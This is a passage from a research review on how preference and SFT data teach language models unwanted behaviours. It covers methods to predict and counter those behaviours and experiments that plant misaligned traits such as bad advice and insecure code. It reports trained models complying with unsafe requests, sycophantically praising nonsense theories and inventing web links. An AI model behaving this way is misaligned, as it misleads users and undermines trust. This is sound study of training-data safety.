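Preference data provide more information, because each pair marks one response as better than another. Bhalla and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire, tried to predict the effects of Olmo 3's roughly 260,000 preference pairs before training on them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features, in this case from a dictionary of about 65,000. A feature often responds to one recognizable kind of content, such as refusals or religious texts.

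The main version of the method has four steps:

1. Group features that tend to be active together. This gave 814 groups, which serve as concepts.
2. Sort the preference pairs into 512 clusters by which concepts appear in either response, ignoring which response is the chosen one.
3. For each pair and concept, calculate the share of the concept's features that are active in the chosen response minus the share active in the rejected response.
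4. Compare the average difference inside a cluster with the average outside it, and keep only results that have the same sign in both halves of the data.

The comparison in the last step corrects for general differences between chosen and rejected responses. If chosen responses are longer, for example, they will activate more features of almost every kind.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data with DPO and compared its responses before and after. The predictions explained 90 percent of the variation in how much the concepts changed ($R^2=0.9$). A second version, which looks for responses favored on particular kinds of prompt, reached an $R^2$ of 0.58. Many of its prompt clusters each contain only about 0.1 percent of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, and may be too small to change behavior much. The researchers checked the predictions on prompts from the preference data,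 so accuracy could be lower on other prompts.

The method found many preference pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests, and Ai2 (2026) attributes part of the loss of refusals after DPO to them. The four models that lost refusals were two Olmo models and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Unlike the other three, the 70B model was trained by Bhalla and colleagues on Tülu 3's preference data.

After DPO, Llama 3.1 8B also praised users for nonsensical physics theories and added more web links to answers on sensitive topics, though nearly all the links were invented. It became more likely to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a behavior that, as Goodfire points out, no one would think to test for.

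### Four ways to counter a lesson

To prevent such lessons, Bhalla and colleagues start from the formula for the model that best trades reward against drift. If the reward is a sum of terms $r_i$, one for each concept the labels happen to favor, that model is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\prod_i e^{r_i(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each concept multiplies the probability of a response by its own factor, so cancelling one term should leave the rest alone. They tried four ways of cancelling a term:

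- Filtering removes the pairs, or only the words, that express the concept.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompt that asks for the concept. The model can then attribute the concept to the instruction, which is absent when people use the model.
- Steering adds the concept's direction to the activations during training, so the model already expresses the concept and has less need to learn it.
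- Reward shaping subtracts a multiple of the concept's score from the reward.

The researchers first planted five traits, including formality, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins, in about 5 percent of the SFT and preference data. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses on one set of tests. All four methods reduced the planted traits. Filtering individual words was less reliable for broad traits, such as overconfidence, because no particular words define them. The planted traits were easier targets than natural habits, since the researchers knew what they had planted and could build a detector for it.

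On the unmodified preference data, filtering words and reward shaping were best at limiting bold type, emoji, tables and other formatting. They generally brought formatting back to about its level before DPO with little loss of accuracy. This doesn't conflict with the failure to remove bold type from Olmo 3's SFT, because Bhalla and colleagues counted a return to the SFT level as success, while Rosser and Lee were trying to remove a tendency that the midtrained model already had.

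For refusals, reward shaping gave the most consistent results across the four models. It increased refusals of harmful requests without a matching increase for harmless ones, and kept much of DPO's improvement in capabilities. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers dropped it from these tests.

The very specific behaviors were harder to prevent. The best intervention for each reduced it on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for invented links. Bhalla and colleagues used a text search to remove the fan-fiction pairs, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. They found a much larger cluster of similar stories in Olmo's SFT data. They argue that the model had already learned the behavior and that DPO on related material, such as other fan fiction, strengthened it.

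### Bad advice varies in its effect

Planted data can also show whether removing the highest-scoring examples is better than removing others of the same kind. *Concept Influence* tested this on four datasets in which half of the examples were bad: offensive opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong math solutions. After a model was fine-tuned on each mixture, a judge rated its answers for an "evil" trait from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the rating. Training on only the highest-scoring 10 to 20 percent could make the model worse than training on everything. For insecure code, the rating rose from about 1 with the full dataset to about 10 with only the selected examples.

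The attribution method mattered most when the training data looked unlike the behavior. Simple activation scores did well on medical advice and opinions, but sometimes failed completely to find the incorrect math solutions that made the model more evil. Gradient scores were more robust on the math data but took about 20 times as long to compute, not counting the Hessian.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used a LoRA adapter to fine-tune the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of career advice, all harmful, and measured how often it gave misaligned answers to 44 other questions. To compare ways of filtering this data, they trained 12 models for each filter, with four initializations and three data orders, so these results are much less likely to reflect training noise than most in this literature.

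| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% with the highest influence | about 40% |
| 20% with the lowest influence | almost 55% |
| 20% rated most harmful by WildGuard | no significant change |
| 20% rated least harmful by WildGuard | about 47% |

Harmfulness ratings from WildGuard, a moderation model, predicted the effect of removing data less well than influence scores did, so the most harmful-looking advice wasn't necessarily the advice that misaligned the model most. Paulo and colleagues also had a judge rate the examples on qualities such as wrongness, subtlety and overconfidence. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to have more influence, but selecting data by these ratings worked less well than using the influence scores.

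Removing the most influential fifth of the data still eliminated only about a ninth of the misalignment. Training on a random 5 percent of the data, or 295 examples, misaligned the model slightly more than training on all 5,900. Bad examples can evidently be so redundant that a filter has to catch nearly all of them. In the planted financial test, the judge missed 163 of the 6,000 bad examples, and misalignment still disappeared. Those 163 were about 2.7 percent of the bad examples, which is between the 1 percent that Paulo and colleagues found too little to cause much misalignment and the 5 percent they found sufficient, and they were mixed with thousands of harmless examples.

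The most influential examples also differed between models. When Paulo and colleagues filtered Olmo's data with scores computed on Qwen or Llama, the choice of examples generally mattered less than when they used Olmo's own scores. A dataset cleaned for one base model may therefore need to be cleaned again for another.

Filtering has also looked promising on a real SFT dataset. In *Concept Influence*, training Qwen2 7B on English conversations from OpenAssistant raised its conversation score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the safest 5 percent of the data, as ranked by an activation score, gave the same conversation score and an evil rating of 0.8. Some of this difference may come from training on less data, since the evil rating rose with the amount of data. *Concept Influence* avoided the newer Qwen2.5 because its base model already followed instructions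 well, probably as a result of midtraining. Rosser and Lee suspect the same complication in Olmo 3.

### Why did the OLMo 2 repair work?

The training stage is the most obvious difference between the OLMo 2 repair and the failed attempts on SFT data, but it can't fully explain the results. The same scoring method had little effect on sycophancy when Blank and colleagues applied it to Olmo 3's preference data, and filtering did change refusal even in SFT.

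Using an adapter also can't explain by itself why filtering worked for some behaviors and not others, because filtering changed both refusal and the planted financial advice in adapter runs. An adapter might still make it harder to remove habits that the model already has. How narrow a behavior is doesn't explain the difference either, since the fan-fiction habit is extremely narrow, yet removing its examples didn't stop it from growing.

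Two other properties fit the results better: whether the model had the behavior before the training stage, and whether particular examples clearly teach it.

| Behavior | Stage | Present beforehand? | Clear examples? | Effect of removing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance (Goodfire) | DPO | No | Many | Fell by 63% |
| Planted misalignment (Rosser and Lee) | SFT | No | Half of the data | Fell to zero |
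| Refusal (Rosser and Lee) | SFT | Little | Yes | Fell more than with random removal |
| Bold type (Rosser and Lee) | SFT | Yes | Many | No clear effect |
| Validating feelings (Rosser and Lee) | SFT | Little | Few | No clear effect |
| Fan fiction (Bhalla and colleagues) | DPO | Probably | Yes | Still increased |
| Giving in to pushback (Blank and colleagues) | DPO | At a lower rate | None found | Little effect |

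Removal worked in the three cases where the behavior was new and had clear examples. Seven cases from four research teams are too few to establish this as a rule, and the behaviors weren't chosen to test it.

The OLMo 2 data had another advantage, because some of the pairs rewarded refusal. Once the pairs that rewarded compliance were removed, these pushed the model back toward refusing. An SFT mixture has no comparable examples that discourage bold type, because a plain-text answer only shows the model another way to respond.

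The Qwen pairs behind Olmo 3's sycophancy also lack opposing examples, since the same model wrote every chosen response. Blank and colleagues selected the pairs that should increase sycophancy the most, but training on them had hardly more effect than training on random pairs. The same selection method worked on Tülu 2.5's preference data, so it seems to have failed here because the signal is spread so evenly across the Qwen pairs. Blank and colleagues also replaced DPO with six related training methods, and each made the model at least as sycophantic as DPO did. Changing the loss is therefore unlikely to reduce sycophancy if it still contrasts the same two teachers.

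### Removing, relabeling or adding data

Relabeling pairs can change the behavior more than removing them, as it did in OLMo 2, because a swapped pair trains the model toward the opposite behavior. A third option is to add new pairs that reward refusal. If every pair had the same influence, adding one would have the same effect as removing a pair that rewards compliance, without having to find the pairs responsible.

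Relabeling is also riskier, because it teaches the opposite lesson even when the original label was reasonable. In one of OLMo 2's highest-scoring pairs, the chosen response was a poem mocking a public figure's appearance and the rejected response was a refusal. Swapping them teaches the model to refuse satire. Swapping also caused the small loss on GSM8K noted earlier. Swapping every Qwen pair was a useful experiment because it almost eliminated Olmo 3's sycophancy, but it is a poor repair because it also rewarded the model for writing like the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B.

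In SFT, the equivalent of relabeling is rewriting the responses. This worked better than deletion in the abstention experiments described earlier, possibly because rewriting shows the model what to do instead. Deleting an example removes one source of a behavior, but other data or an earlier training stage may still support it.

Adding counterexamples has a similar advantage. It reduced Tülu 3's false denials about inventors and restored refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data. Rosser and Lee also produced refusals in the coding-only model by adding examples. The main side effect to check for is that new refusal examples can also teach a model to refuse harmless requests. No one has compared removal, relabeling and counterexamples on the same behavior with equal amounts of data, so it isn't clear which gives the best balance.

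Reward shaping is a softer form of relabeling. It can work like the length penalty for DPO, with a score for harmful compliance in place of length. The model then learns less from pairs that reward compliance and more from pairs that reward refusal. Filtering removes the pairs that reward compliance but gives no extra weight to those that reward refusal. This helps explain why Bhalla and colleagues could use reward shaping to make models refuse harmful requests more often, and why they describe filtering as only able to prevent a model from learning a behavior.

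When Bhalla and colleagues used shaping to make a model more playful, accuracy on general benchmarks fell roughly in proportion to the strength of the shaping. When they used it to reduce general sycophancy, stronger shaping brought sycophancy back down only to about the SFT model's level, then began to reduce accuracy. The SFT model was already highly sycophantic on these tests, and the preference data contained few examples that could teach it to be less so.

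Any of these changes can also affect behaviors that no one meant to change. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold type, other kinds usually declined too. Detectors built from the sparse autoencoder's features were more selective but removed less of the targeted formatting. Steering the chosen responses with a refusal direction during training weakened that direction's effect on the finished model, which would have made it harder for developers to control refusals with it later. Applying the direction to the rejected responses instead largely avoided this problem.
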